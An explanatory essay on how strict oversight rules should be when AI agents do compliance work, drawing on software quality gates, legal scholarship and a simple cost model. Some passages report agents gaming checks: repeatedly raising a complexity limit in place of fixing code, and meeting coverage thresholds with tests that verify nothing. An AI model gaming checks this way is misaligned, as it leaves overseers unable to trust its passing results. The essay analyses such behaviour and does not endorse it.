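# How Strict Should Oversight Rules Be When AI Agents Do the Compliance Work?

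## Oversight rules and what decides how strict they should be

An oversight rule is a requirement that an overseer sets for how people or machines do a piece of work, or for the result. Examples include the requirements in building codes, the reporting duties that a financial regulator places on banks, and the tests that a software team requires before it accepts a change to its program. Stricter rules generally catch more faults, but they are more burdensome to follow. Much of that burden has long been human time, because someone had to read the rule, do the extra work and produce evidence of having done it. Overseers have often kept rules lenient for that reason, even where they would have preferred stricter ones.

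AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, now do much of the compliance work. Their use has gone furthest in software. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that had spent five months building a product with no hand-written code. The company's coding agent, Codex, wrote the application, its tests and the configuration of the automated checks. If obeying a rule takes almost no human effort, the old reason for leniency seems to go away, and some engineers and lawyers conclude that rules should get stricter. Others think that human effort was never the main burden, or that it has only shifted to other people.

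### One software change and three rules

Suppose a developer wants to change how an online shop calculates delivery charges. The team keeps its code on GitHub, a hosting platform, where developers propose changes through pull requests. A pull request is a set of edits that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it into the main copy. The team has three rules. A linter, which is a program that checks code for faults without running it, must report no errors. The team's tests must execute at least 80% of the new code. One person other than the author must approve the change.

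These are ordinary rules. Sonar, which sells code-analysis software, lists the 80% figure as the default in its *Introduction to quality gates*, along with a 3% limit on duplicated code. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains how a team makes such rules binding. An administrator marks certain checks and approvals as required, and the platform blocks the merge until the change has them.

When a person writes the change, they also do nearly all the work of satisfying the first two rules. The developer writes the new calculation, runs the linter, fixes the problems it reports, finds that the tests cover only 64% of the new code, and spends the afternoon writing more. Then a colleague reads the result for half an hour, asks a question or two, and approves it.

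When an agent does the same job, the developer describes the change in a few sentences and no longer loses an afternoon to it. GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, works in a temporary environment where, according to GitHub, it can run the tests and linters before it submits anything. The change still needs approval, which on GitHub can involve more people than before. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asked for the change should check it thoroughly, but their approval does not count toward the required number, so a second reviewer has to approve it as well. Two people therefore have to read the code, since the developer no longer knows it from having written it. By default, someone must also press a button before the project's automated workflows run on the agent's edits, because those workflows may have access to secrets.

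*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (May 2026), a first-hand account, shows the same shift in one developer's work. While building an internal dashboard, the developer set limits on properties such as the length and complexity of functions, and wrote custom error messages telling the agent what to do when it hit one. The agent could fix the code, suppress the warning with a written reason or, for numerical limits, raise the limit slightly. The developer found the resulting exceptions a good place to start the code review. The agent kept raising the limit on complexity, although it proposed good improvements when the developer pushed. The developer then found that they had forgotten to write any guidance for that rule. The agent now did the fixing, but a person still had to write the messages, read the exceptions and notice that the agent kept raising the same limit.

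### The working vocabulary

A *gate* is a point where work stops until it satisfies a rule, such as the merge in the example. A *checker* is whatever decides whether the work satisfies the rule, and it can be a program, a model or a person. The checkers for the delivery-charge change are a linter, a coverage tool and a colleague. A model can now do the colleague's job too. In September 2026 GitHub announced that a model's approval can count toward the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain parts of the code.

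*Compliance labour* is the work of satisfying a rule and showing that one has satisfied it, such as the afternoon of test-writing. The term excludes the effects of whatever the rule forbids or changes. If the linter bans a fast but risky way of writing a loop and the shop's website runs slower as a result, the slowdown is a drawback of the rule that no amount of cheap labour can remove.

*Reviewer cost* is the human attention that approvals, exceptions and flagged work take up. A survey suggests that it varies from change to change, rather than being a fixed half-hour. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they handle pull requests written by AI. It distinguishes whether a change is correct from whether it is *reviewable*, meaning that it comes with enough context and evidence, a limited scope, and a human who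 answers for it. When a correct change lacks reasons, validation or an owner, the reviewer has to supply them, and Rahman and colleagues call this shortfall "reviewability debt". The findings come from self-reports and answers to hypothetical scenarios, so they show how reviewers describe their work but don't measure how long it takes. In the example, the agent's change can pass the linter and the coverage threshold and still leave the colleague with more to do than the developer's own version would have.

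A *false positive* is a warning about work that has nothing wrong with it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, which describes the company's practice as of early 2018, uses a different definition for static analysis (software that inspects code without running it). It counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it, so even an accurate warning can be a false positive. This difference matters once agents are involved. One check at Google caught programmers passing the wrong number of arguments to a printing function. About once a week someone complained that the check was mistaken, although it was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the message.

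Google's engineers could judge an analysis tool by developers' complaints about its warnings. If complaints ran above 10%, they disabled the tool until its author improved it. An agent ordered to clear every warning doesn't complain. It acts on good and bad warnings alike, so the checker would look close to perfect by Google's measure. It is therefore safer here to define a false alarm as a warning about sound work.

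### Strictness has several dimensions

Strictness is how much a set of rules demands. It depends on how many rules there are, how high the thresholds are, how exact the wording is, whether a failure blocks the work, and how hard it is to get an exception. People who argue about "stricter rules" often mean only one of these, usually the threshold.

Sonar's own products show that a team can tighten without touching it. The gate that the company recommended for AI-written code, described in Sonar's *Quality gates for AI code*, kept the 80% coverage and 3% duplication limits of the default gate. What it added were conditions on the whole codebase, where the default looks only at new code. (The company has since replaced it with a gate for code that agents write or modify, according to Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI*.)

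Rules also differ in how exact they are. Unlike "keep functions readable", the rule "no function longer than 50 lines" leaves nothing to the author's judgment and is far easier for a machine to check. But an exact rule can work against its own purpose. In the dashboard project, the length limits led the agent to split up a lot of code usefully, but in the part of the program that draws the web page, they also produced chains of ever smaller components that passed a growing number of values down to one another. A rule is *over-specified* when it demands details its purpose does not need, and exact wording makes that mistake easier to make.

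An operator can change whether breaking a rule blocks an action without changing the rule's text. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes three levels for Sentinel, a tool in which companies write rules as code. For example, a rule might allow teams to release software only during business hours. If the rule is *advisory*, a release at night produces a warning but goes ahead. If it is *soft mandatory*, the release is blocked unless someone overrides the rule, and the record shows that they did so knowingly. If it is *hard mandatory*, the release is blocked unless someone removes the rule.

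Default settings can also contain exceptions that are easy to miss. GitHub exempts administrators from a branch's restrictions unless the team turns on a setting to include them, so two projects with identical written rules may differ a good deal in practice.

These dimensions can move in opposite directions. Google ran its checks at two points in the workflow and held them to different standards. A check that stopped the program from building had to produce no effective false positives and concern correctness, not style. A check that only left a comment during code review could have up to 10% effective false positives, so engineers could use comments for rules that were useful but too unreliable to block anyone. A team that starts with twelve blocking rules, demotes eight of them to warnings and adds twenty new warnings ends up with thirty-two rules, only four of which can stop a change.

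Whether that team has become stricter depends on who is complying. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that developers ignored compiler warnings but could hardly ignore errors that broke the build, so the new regime is laxer for a person in a hurry. An agent told to leave no warnings behind has to follow all thirty-two rules. The distinction between advice and obligation, which mattered a lot in human teams, partly disappears when the worker never gets bored of following advice.

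### What compliance costs consist of

Regulators have been classifying the costs of rules for longer than software teams have, and their basic distinction is between paperwork and substance. The OECD (2014), in guidance for governments on estimating these costs, defines administrative burdens as the costs of meeting information obligations, which include keeping records ready for inspection as well as submitting them. Substantive compliance costs are the other direct costs to those who must comply, such as staff time, equipment, materials and outside consultants. If a new energy standard requires builders to fit double-glazed windows, the extra price of the glass is a substantive cost, and the cost of completing the form that certifies it is administrative. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) makes the same distinction, using "adjustment costs" for substance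 and "administrative costs" for paperwork.

In the delivery-charge example, the coverage report and the written description of the change are administrative. Rewriting the calculation to pass the linter and writing the new tests are substantive.

The division between what agents can and cannot take over does not match the division between the two kinds of compliance. Both kinds involve labour, but only the substantive kind involves much physical material. In software, almost every substantive change is made by typing, so an agent can do nearly all of both kinds, which may be why engineers find it natural to say that compliance has become free. Other industries depend more on physical work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a legal paper whose two authors place themselves on opposite sides of the debate about regulating AI, cites estimates that quality requirements add 23% to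 the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% to the cost of steel. An agent might draft some of the records behind that premium, but it cannot physically test the steel.

The same paper gives two more examples of compliance burdens that AI agents would not reduce. An agent that works through a computer cannot physically guard a data centre. And if a law made AI developers wait six months before releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their most advanced models, better compliance software would not shorten the wait.

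Some costs fall outside the split. The OECD separately counts what governments, as overseers, spend on assessing applications and on inspection and enforcement. The counterpart in a software team is reviewer cost. The European Commission adds "hassle costs", such as needless waiting and redundant provisions, but admits that most assessments omit them because they are poorly defined. Rules can also prevent work from happening at all. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper which found that the EU's data protection regulation led about a third of the apps on Google's store to disappear. Cheaper paperwork might have saved some of those apps, but not any whose main business the regulation prohibited.

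### A simple model of how strict to be

A small model keeps these costs apart. It is a constructed illustration: the numbers come from no study, and only the direction in which the answer moves means anything. Let s be strictness, squeezed into a single number for convenience. The net value of a rule set is

V(s) = q(20s − s²) − cs − rs − s²

The bracket is the benefit strictness would bring if passing a check always served the check's purpose. It rises quickly at first and then flattens, because the first few rules catch the common faults and later ones catch rarer ones. The factor q, between 0 and 1, is the share of that benefit the rules actually deliver, and it equals 1 when every pass serves its purpose. The dashboard project had an example of a lower q. One file showed 100% statement coverage although it had no unit tests (tests of its individual functions), because a broad test of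 the whole application happened to run its code. When the developer used a tool to introduce small deliberate errors into that file, thirteen of them went undetected.

In the next two terms, c is the cost of compliance labour per unit of strictness and r is the cost of reviewers per unit. The last term, s², represents good work that the rules block or damage. It covers the false positives, the contorted code, the delays and the apps that never appear. It grows faster than strictness, on the assumption that an overseer picks the least harmful rules first.

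To find the best level, collect the terms:

V(s) = (20q − c − r)s − (q + 1)s²

The slope of this curve is 20q − c − r − 2(q + 1)s. Strictness is worth adding as long as the slope is positive, so the best point is where it reaches zero:

s* = (20q − c − r) / (2q + 2)

The curve bends downward everywhere, so this is a maximum. If 20q is less than c + r, the formula gives a negative number, and the best policy is to have no rules of this kind.

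| Case | c | r | q | Best strictness s* | Net value at s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the compliance work | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Agents do it for nothing | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| Reviewer cost also rises | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 24.5 |
| Passing also means less | 0 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.7 |

In the starting case, the overseer stops at a strictness of 2. At that level, a small increase in strictness would bring a benefit of 16 per unit, offset by 10 in compliance labour, 2 in reviewing and 4 in damaged work. Without the compliance labour, the overseer should raise strictness to 4.5, more than double. Sonar, which has a commercial interest in stricter gates, expresses the same intuition when it says that "you can afford to be stricter" because an AI can produce code and tests with little effort. It says a 90% coverage requirement slows a human developer down but is "just another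 prompt" for an agent.

The third and fourth cases keep compliance labour at zero and change the other quantities. With reviewer cost at 6, the optimum falls to 3.5, which is still well above the starting value. With q at one half, it falls to 1.33, so the rules should be looser than when people did everything by hand, even though compliance labour is free. Free compliance labour therefore favours stricter rules only if the other terms stay the same or change little.

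In the formula, c and r appear only as a sum, so each unit of effort that moves from the author to the reviewer leaves the optimum unchanged. Starting from free compliance labour and q = 1, reviewer cost would have to rise from 2 to 12 before the optimum fell back to its old level of 2. The model is much more sensitive to q. With reviewer cost at 6, the optimum returns to 2 if q falls to 0.625.

A wrong guess can also make the rules do more harm than good. If a team sees c disappear and tightens its rules from 2 to 4.5, not knowing that it is in the fourth case, the rules will have a net value of about −12. Leaving them at 2 would have given a net value of +2.

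The model overstates the benefit of strictness because it treats q as a constant. In practice q probably falls as s rises, because an author, human or otherwise, is most tempted to write tests that run the code but verify nothing when adding the last ten points of test coverage. If so, the best strictness is lower than the formula gives. The damage term is also a reason for caution, since doubling it, with everything else as in the second case, lowers the best strictness from 4.5 to 3.

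Some evidence already suggests that reviewer cost is not fixed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Compared with early 2025, pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company did not meet all of this load with extra reviewer hours. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. In the model's terms, part of the rise in r may have appeared as a fall in q, since an approval from someone who had no time to look is worth less. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though He and colleagues note that this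 measure misses slower kinds of harm. The study also did not test the effect of tightening the rules, since the strain on reviewers came from volume alone.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite view of the same bottleneck. It argues that coding agents can now meet every stated goal of human review, so teams should drop mandatory human inspection and let agents verify the work. With r = 0, free compliance labour and q = 1, the formula gives a best strictness of 5. That is a sizeable gain over the third case, where reviewers are overloaded, but it assumes that q stays at 1 without human reviewers, which the formula cannot show.

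Most of the disagreement over strictness is about the sizes of these terms. Advocates of stricter rules point to the collapse of c. Others would tighten the rules only with proof that c has fallen, and some lawyers would write that condition into the law through *automatability triggers*, clauses under which a rule takes effect only once software can do the compliance work cheaply and accurately. Opponents expect q to fall through *checker gaming*, which is satisfying the checker without serving the purpose of the rule. They also expect r to grow through *approval fatigue*, as reviewers who face too many routine requests become less attentive. Some opponents would add that the s² term at the end was always the largest cost.

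## The case for stricter rules

*Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) makes the broadest claim about the fall in compliance labour. Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, predicts that AI will push the cost of complying with regulation so close to zero that people should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. His prediction covers every kind of regulation, from tax to climate to consumer protection. He thinks opponents of a new rule will have to stop objecting to the work it creates. They could still argue that the rule addresses an unimportant problem, fits the problem badly or favours some companies over others, and he expects many proposed rules to fail on such grounds.

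In the model's terms, Ohm says that c is about to fall to almost nothing, and he leaves the other terms open.

### Compliance as routine office work

Ohm reasons that most compliance work is routine legal work, closer to reviewing a simple contract than to advising on strategy. AI is starting to automate legal work, and it should automate routine tasks first. Ohm therefore expects AI to affect compliance staff sooner and more thoroughly than lawyers.

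Ohm argues that compliance is routine by pointing to American law schools, several of which now offer compliance degrees. These tend to take one year instead of three, are often taught online, and suit students who don't need to practise law. As evidence of what AI can do, he cites studies in which language models passed the bar exam, and controlled experiments in which law students worked faster with AI tools and, on most tasks, better. The degrees are weak evidence because they show how much law a person must learn for the job, not how well a model does it. The experiments are stronger evidence, but even when a tool makes a lawyer faster, the lawyer's remaining hours must still be paid for. Only agents that work without the lawyer would bring the cost near zero, and in September 2025 Ohm was mostly predicting such agents.

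The word "compliance" also covers less in the essay than in ordinary speech. Ohm counts the effort of finding out what a law requires, assessing risks, coordinating people, keeping records and writing reports, including steps that used to need human judgment. He leaves out any change in behaviour, system design or organisational structure that the law demands. His example is a ban on facial recognition, which might force a police department to dismantle its systems and find other ways to investigate crimes, at great expense. None of that expense would count as compliance burden. A regulation could therefore ruin a company and still have a compliance cost of zero in Ohm's sense. His claim that compliance "is now basically free" doesn't cover the cost of making the changes a law requires.

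Engineers can claim more than this, since an agent working on software also makes most of the changes that a rule demands.

### Ohm's walk through the EU AI Act

Ohm's main example is the European Union's AI Act. He chose it partly because critics call it cripplingly burdensome and partly because the companies it covers are the best placed to use AI for compliance. He matches each of the Act's duties to something that models do well.

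The first task is to understand the Act, which is as long as a novel and hard to read. Teams of lawyers would need weeks to organise its requirements, while a model can summarise them in seconds. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must then record dozens of kinds of information, such as the system's intended purpose, architecture and development steps. They must also assess whether their datasets are large enough, suitable and free of bias, and write technical documentation for the authorities and clear instructions for the businesses that will use the system. Companies must also make sure that their staff know enough about AI. Many do this with training videos, which Ohm notes that models can now generate. For cybersecurity, however, he expects human experts to remain necessary for some time.

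Ohm concludes that AI can automate every one of these duties "partially or entirely", but much depends on how many it can automate only partially. Most of the duties require someone to establish a fact and then write it down. A model can write that a hiring system's training data represent older applicants fairly, but someone has to examine the data to know whether that is true, and may have to collect information that the company never recorded. If the data are skewed, the company has to fix them, and Ohm's definition excludes the cost of the repair. An agent with access to the company's files could also do much of the examining, but Ohm did not test this. He compared a list of duties with a list of abilities, and he calls the exercise "back-of-the-envelope".

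Ohm argues that the case for regulating AI holds even if language models make too many mistakes to do compliance work, because AI that can't be trusted with fairly simple compliance tasks is dangerous enough to need strict regulation. This argument has some force for AI companies, but it doesn't support his general thesis. If the models are unreliable, a bank or a chemical plant still has to pay people to do its compliance work, so the old objection to new rules on banks and chemical plants remains as strong as before. Ohm accepts that unreliable models would disprove his thesis.

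He also concedes that some costs will remain. Setting up and running agents takes money and energy. Badly drafted laws are hard to automate, because a model can't settle what an ambiguous clause means. And some rules require people to deal with one another, such as rules that a company's board must scrutinise a decision or that the company must consult the public. An agent can't take over that work without defeating the rule. This last exception covers much of oversight, because oversight rules are often meant to make a responsible person look at something.

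### A warning about laws nobody can read

Ohm worries that if compliance were free, legislators would write laws too complicated for people to understand. When people did the compliance work, complicated laws were expensive to follow, which gave lawmakers a reason to keep them simple. Suppose a tax authority wants to replace forty deductions with four thousand, each fitted to a narrow set of circumstances. Accountants would once have protested. With agents preparing every return, the longer list takes taxpayers hardly any more effort, but no voter, journalist or judge can understand it well enough to see whom it favours.

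Ohm is open to more demanding rules but opposes ones so intricate that only software can follow them. He expects such intricate laws to breed fraud and the exploitation of loopholes, as regulators and companies answer each other's complexity with more complexity. He wants rules to stay "human-scale" even when machines do the complying, but he doesn't propose any mechanism for keeping them that way. Lawmakers would have to use their own judgment to limit complexity that cost used to prevent.

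### The LAION case

Ohm's third piece of evidence is a German court case, which he reads as an early sign of judges expecting more from companies because language models make the extra work easy. The defendant was LAION, a non-profit that publishes a free dataset for training AI, with 5.85 billion entries, each linking to an image on the web and describing it. To build the dataset in 2021, LAION downloaded the images and ran software to check that the descriptions matched. One image was a watermarked preview of a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke, on a stock photo agency's website. The agency's terms of use prohibited access by bots and scraping programs, and Kneschke sued for copyright infringement.

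German law allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of works to extract information. Rights holders can opt out, but for works on the internet the opt-out is valid only if it is "machine-readable". They cannot opt out of a separate exception that covers mining for scientific research.

What scrapers had to do depended heavily on whether the agency's terms counted as machine-readable. Much of the earlier legal commentary had focused on robots.txt, a small file in a fixed format that lists which bots a website allows or blocks, and which a scraper can check easily. If an ordinary English sentence also counts, a scraper has to find the terms of use on every site, read them and work out whether they forbid data mining. A language model might be able to do that for billions of images, which is too many for any staff of human readers.

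In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg leaned towards the more demanding reading. It noted that the AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to identify opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology, which in its view includes software that understands ordinary text. It also thought the law had to balance the interests of miners and rights holders, so the technical solution easiest for miners could not be decisive. It also saw a contradiction in letting developers use the exception to build ever better text-reading models while excusing them from using such models to read the opt-outs.

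Ohm overstates the ruling when he writes that the court "agreed" with the copyright side about this, and the main text of his essay does not mention that LAION won. The court dismissed the claim because the scientific research exception covered the copying. It expressly said that it did not have to decide on the opt-out, and it only indicated which way it leaned. A Dutch case note, *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), therefore classes the remarks as *obiter dictum*, meaning comments that do not determine the result.

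Kneschke appealed and lost again in December 2025, and this time the judges also ruled against him on the opt-out. According to the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the appeal court's press release, LAION could rely on the general data mining exception as well as the research one, because the agency's terms were not machine-readable. The terms never mentioned data mining by name. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that a machine would have had to interpret them, and the court held that the necessary technology did not exist in 2021.

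Ohm's example is therefore much weaker than it looked when he wrote about it, but it still suggests that a duty can become stricter while its wording stays the same. Both courts judged machine-readability by the technology available at the time of the copying. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* concludes that a court might well decide differently about identical events in 2025, when language models could read such terms. Under this approach, somebody has to prove what the technology could do and when. Kneschke had to and failed, as the summary of the appeal ruling in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) shows. Lawyers who favour automatability triggers would rather have the statute say in advance how to establish this.

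The question is still open. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. A few days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to refer the dispute to the EU's top court. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision.

### Rules that would annoy people

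In software, people have already tightened their rules as well as predicting that compliance will take little work. The most detailed account is Lopopolo's, from the OpenAI team that let Codex write its entire product. After five months, the code came to about a million lines, and a team of three engineers, which later grew to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or about 3.5 per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

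The team imposed a rigid structure on all this code. Within each area of the product, such as the app's settings, code is divided into a fixed series of layers, from basic data definitions through configuration, data storage and services to the user interface. One layer may depend on another only in a set direction. Functions that every area needs, such as logging in, must enter through a single interface. An automated check rejects any shortcut an agent takes between layers. Lopopolo says companies usually put off this sort of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers.

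The team needed it early because Codex copies the patterns already in the codebase, including the poor ones, so one careless shortcut can be repeated many times. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they could not keep up. They then wrote their preferences down as mechanical rules and had agents look for violations in the background and propose fixes. A person can review most of those fixes in under a minute.

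Many of the rules run as custom linters, which Codex also wrote. They limit file sizes, enforce naming conventions and require consistently structured logs. Their error messages include repair instructions, much like those in the dashboard project. An ordinary linter might report only that a file is too long, but a message written for an agent can add an instruction to move the shared functions into a common package and import them from there. A programmer would find it irritating to see that advice repeatedly, but an agent gets it when it needs it. Lopopolo concedes that such rules "might feel pedantic or constraining" to people. They are worthwhile with agents because a rule, once encoded, applies everywhere at once.

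The team first put its guidance into one long instruction file. That failed, partly because the file left too little room for the task in the agent's working context and partly because nobody could check automatically whether it was still accurate. The engineers cut the file down to a short guide that points to other documents, and when written guidance was not enough, they turned it into an automated check.

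The team was also selective about where to be strict. For example, Codex must validate data on entry to the system, but the team doesn't prescribe a method or software library. Requiring only the result lowers the risk of over-specification.

### Few gates, for the same reason

The same team was lenient about merging code. It let as few checks as possible block a merge, and when a test failed intermittently, it often dealt with the failure in a later run instead of delaying the change. Human review was optional, since agents did almost all of the reviewing. Lopopolo does not list the checks that could still block a merge.

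This is consistent with all the linters because the two kinds of rule use different amounts of human time and attention, which Lopopolo calls the team's one truly scarce resource. A linter needs attention once, when someone decides on the rule, and very little afterwards, however many changes it inspects. Compulsory human approval needs attention for every change. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, with half an hour for each review as in the delivery-charge example, every engineer would spend an hour and three quarters a day reading, or three and a half hours if each change needed two approvals. Meanwhile the agents would be waiting, or piling new work on top of unapproved changes.

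In the model's terms, the team added strictness where r was close to zero and removed it where r was high. Removing strictness depends on mistakes being easy to correct. Lopopolo says that in this setting corrections take little effort and waiting causes costly delays, but that having so few gates would be irresponsible in a team with low output. The product was also an internal beta, used mostly by colleagues at OpenAI. A faulty merge there inconveniences users for an afternoon, whereas one in a payment system can send money to the wrong account before anyone writes the correction.

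### Why 100% and not 95%

Steve Krenzel defends an even more demanding rule in Logic's *AI Is Forcing Us To Write Good Code*. His six-person team requires its tests to execute 100% of the code. Most engineers consider this target wasteful because the last few percent of the code tend to be the most tedious to test and the least likely to contain anything important.

Krenzel replies that the last few percent change what an agent can learn from the coverage report. In a program of 10,000 lines, 95% coverage may leave 500 lines untested, and someone has to judge which ones don't matter. At 99.99%, only one line is untested, but an agent that has just finished a feature can't tell from the report whether it wrote that line or the line was already there. If coverage was 100% before the change, any untested line must result from the change, so the agent can use the report as a to-do list and has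 one less judgment to make.

If this is right, the benefit of strictness doesn't always level off as it does in the model. The final step from 99.99% to 100% could add more benefit than several earlier steps combined. There may be an easier way to get part of that benefit, though. A gate that measures coverage only on new code, as Sonar's default does, already separates the current change from old omissions, and a team could require 100% there without first writing tests for all the code it inherited.

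Krenzel wants full coverage so that every line comes with an executable example of how it behaves. This also makes changes easier to review and leads the team to delete code that no test can reach. He does not claim that full coverage means the code has no bugs, and he denies that the number itself is his team's goal. However, he offers no measurements, and full coverage can hide empty tests, as it did in the dashboard project.

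People also had to do preparatory work before agents could follow the rule quickly. Logic's tests contain more than 10,000 assertions (individual checks) and run in about a minute because the team stores and reuses responses from outside services. Without that, a run would take 20 to 30 minutes, and an agent that ran the tests six times during a task would spend two to three hours on testing instead of six minutes. Krenzel admits that the preparation feels like a tax, and says that teams had been avoiding it for years.

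### Where checking is cheap

Luca Palmieri, who has worked on databases and other infrastructure where failures do serious damage, writes in *Can agentic coding raise the quality bar?* that agents produce code with little effort but nobody can trust it blindly. Verification therefore takes most of the effort and limits how much agent work a team can safely use. The argument has limits, though, because he sees no real drawback to agents when the work is slow to do but quick to verify, or when a mistake would do little damage and even a partial solution helps.

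Much work on quality meets one of those conditions. Palmieri had long wanted a tool that reports how much of each package in a project consists of "unsafe" code, the parts of a Rust program where the compiler no longer guarantees correct use of memory. The tool was never urgent enough to build by hand, and an agent built it. He has also used agents to move small pieces of older C code into Rust, where stricter automatic checks apply. Both examples show a saving of effort that the model leaves out. Agents also reduce the work of building the checkers, so an overseer can adopt rules that used to take too much work to enforce, let alone obey.

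For a harder problem, Palmieri had agents build three versions of a data structure and compared their performance. He could trust the comparison because he already had a thorough set of tests. Without them, he would have had three times as much code to read.

Much of the paperwork that Ohm expects to become free is quick to produce but slow to verify, which is a problem for Ohm's argument. A linter can verify in seconds that a file is under its size limit. An agent can write a risk assessment for a hiring system in minutes, but an expert may need days to find out whether it is right. If the regulator or the company's managers mean to rely on the documents, the saving on writing them may be small compared with the cost of checking them.

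### Results without a comparison

None of these writers compared strict rules with lenient ones. OpenAI's team started with an empty repository, banned hand-written code, built a large amount of tooling and enforced its layers all at once, so its speed can't be credited to the strict rules in particular. The tenth-of-the-time figure is the team's own estimate, and OpenAI sells the agent that did the work. Lopopolo acknowledges that the results depend on this repository's structure and tooling, and that nobody yet knows whether a codebase written entirely by agents stays coherent over several years. Krenzel and Palmieri report their own practice and give no before-and-after defect counts.

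The reports from OpenAI and Logic show that small teams can work quickly under rules that most programmers would have refused to follow by hand, so strict rules need not stop work. To find out whether the rules also improve the product, someone would have to give the same tasks to the same agents under strict and lenient rules, then count the faults that reach users and the hours people spend reviewing.

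## The case for tightening only under conditions

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier agree with Ohm that AI will do a great deal of compliance work, but they expect more of the cost to remain than he does and point out that it has not yet reached zero. O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, tends to worry that AI regulation will come too late, while Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, tends to worry that it will come too early. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published in January 2026, they propose a compromise in which a legislature would pass certain rules now, to take effect only when software could do most of the compliance work cheaply.

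### Which tasks agents can take over

O'Keefe and Frazier expect agents to handle most compliance tasks that someone can do at a computer. For an AI developer, these include testing a model on safety benchmarks, much of the work of protecting its weights from hackers, and compiling the transparency reports that some laws require. Agents could also follow changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, train staff and write to regulators.

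Besides physical work and fixed waiting periods, they exclude tasks that require a human by definition, such as human red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws.

AI might indirectly make even a waiting period less burdensome. Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discussed the six-month wait before a developer may release a model's weights in the podcast interview *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* O'Keefe suggested that if AI helps people study the model faster, three months might bring the same safety benefit, though the legislature would have to shorten the period.

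### Why a rule can come too early

If a reporting duty takes effect two years before the software that makes it easy, every firm must bear the cost of complying without it in the meantime, and the burden is greatest for small firms. Frazier told Rozenshtein that updating a privacy policy may cost a startup about $5,000 in outside legal fees, while a typical startup's total spending is around $55,000 a month. Software that later makes compliance cheaper would not help a startup that had already closed because of such costs.

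Compliance costs do sometimes fall as expected. O'Keefe and Frazier cite the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era rule on power plant emissions. Complying with it became much cheaper than first estimated, largely because renewable energy got cheaper. They still think it is risky to impose a rule today because costs are forecast to fall.

Lawmakers have mostly protected small AI firms with *compute thresholds*, which limit a law to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which cost roughly $100 million in 2023, so only rich companies had to comply. That protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. Newer models can also make up for less training by computing for longer when they answer, so a model below the threshold may be as capable as one above it. Frazier adds that companion chatbots, which worry many state legislators, need little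 computation. O'Keefe and Frazier want to control how much any company pays for compliance, rather than exempt some companies from it.

### The sample clause

Their illustration, which uses placeholder numbers, is a bill against exporting dangerous models without authorisation. It covers models that took more than $10 million of computation to train and that give someone without advanced training in synthetic biology substantial help in engineering a pathogen. Help is substantial if it reliably raises the person's chance of success by 50%, or cuts the cost by 50%, compared with having only the internet.

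To find out whether a model is covered, a developer would have to measure that help, and O'Keefe and Frazier note that the existing methods rely heavily on human experts. A large company could manage this, but a small one might not. They therefore add an *automatability trigger*. The law takes effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system exists that

- can tell whether a model is covered, with a false positive rate and a false negative rate of at most 1% each;
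- is available to all affected firms on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, at no more than $10,000 per evaluation;
- produces a summary that a person can easily interpret and review.

How strict the error rates are in practice depends on how rare dangerous models are. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models and ten of them are dangerous. A tool that just satisfies the clause would have about a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one of the ten, and it would also flag about ten of the 990 harmless models. About half of its alarms would then be false, so even under the clause, someone would still have to read the summaries to identify them.

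It would also be hard to show that a tool is this accurate. To be 95% confident that the tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, a tester would need to see it catch about 300 known examples without a miss. There may not be 300 such models, in which case the Secretary would have to rely on substitutes, such as harmless models altered to resemble dangerous ones. The clause leaves that to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion".

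The price cap is a thousandth of the smallest training cost that the law covers, but it applies only to the evaluation. It does not cover the time a firm spends preparing the model and contesting a false alarm, or the income it loses if it is not allowed to export the model. In the earlier model, the trigger guarantees a low c for one task and does not affect the damage term.

Without the requirement of fair terms, a large developer could build the tool, trigger the law and then refuse to let its competitors use it. O'Keefe and Frazier also consider a subsidy for small labs, and leave open whether a firm could insist on evaluating its models by hand.

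### A trigger that fires too late

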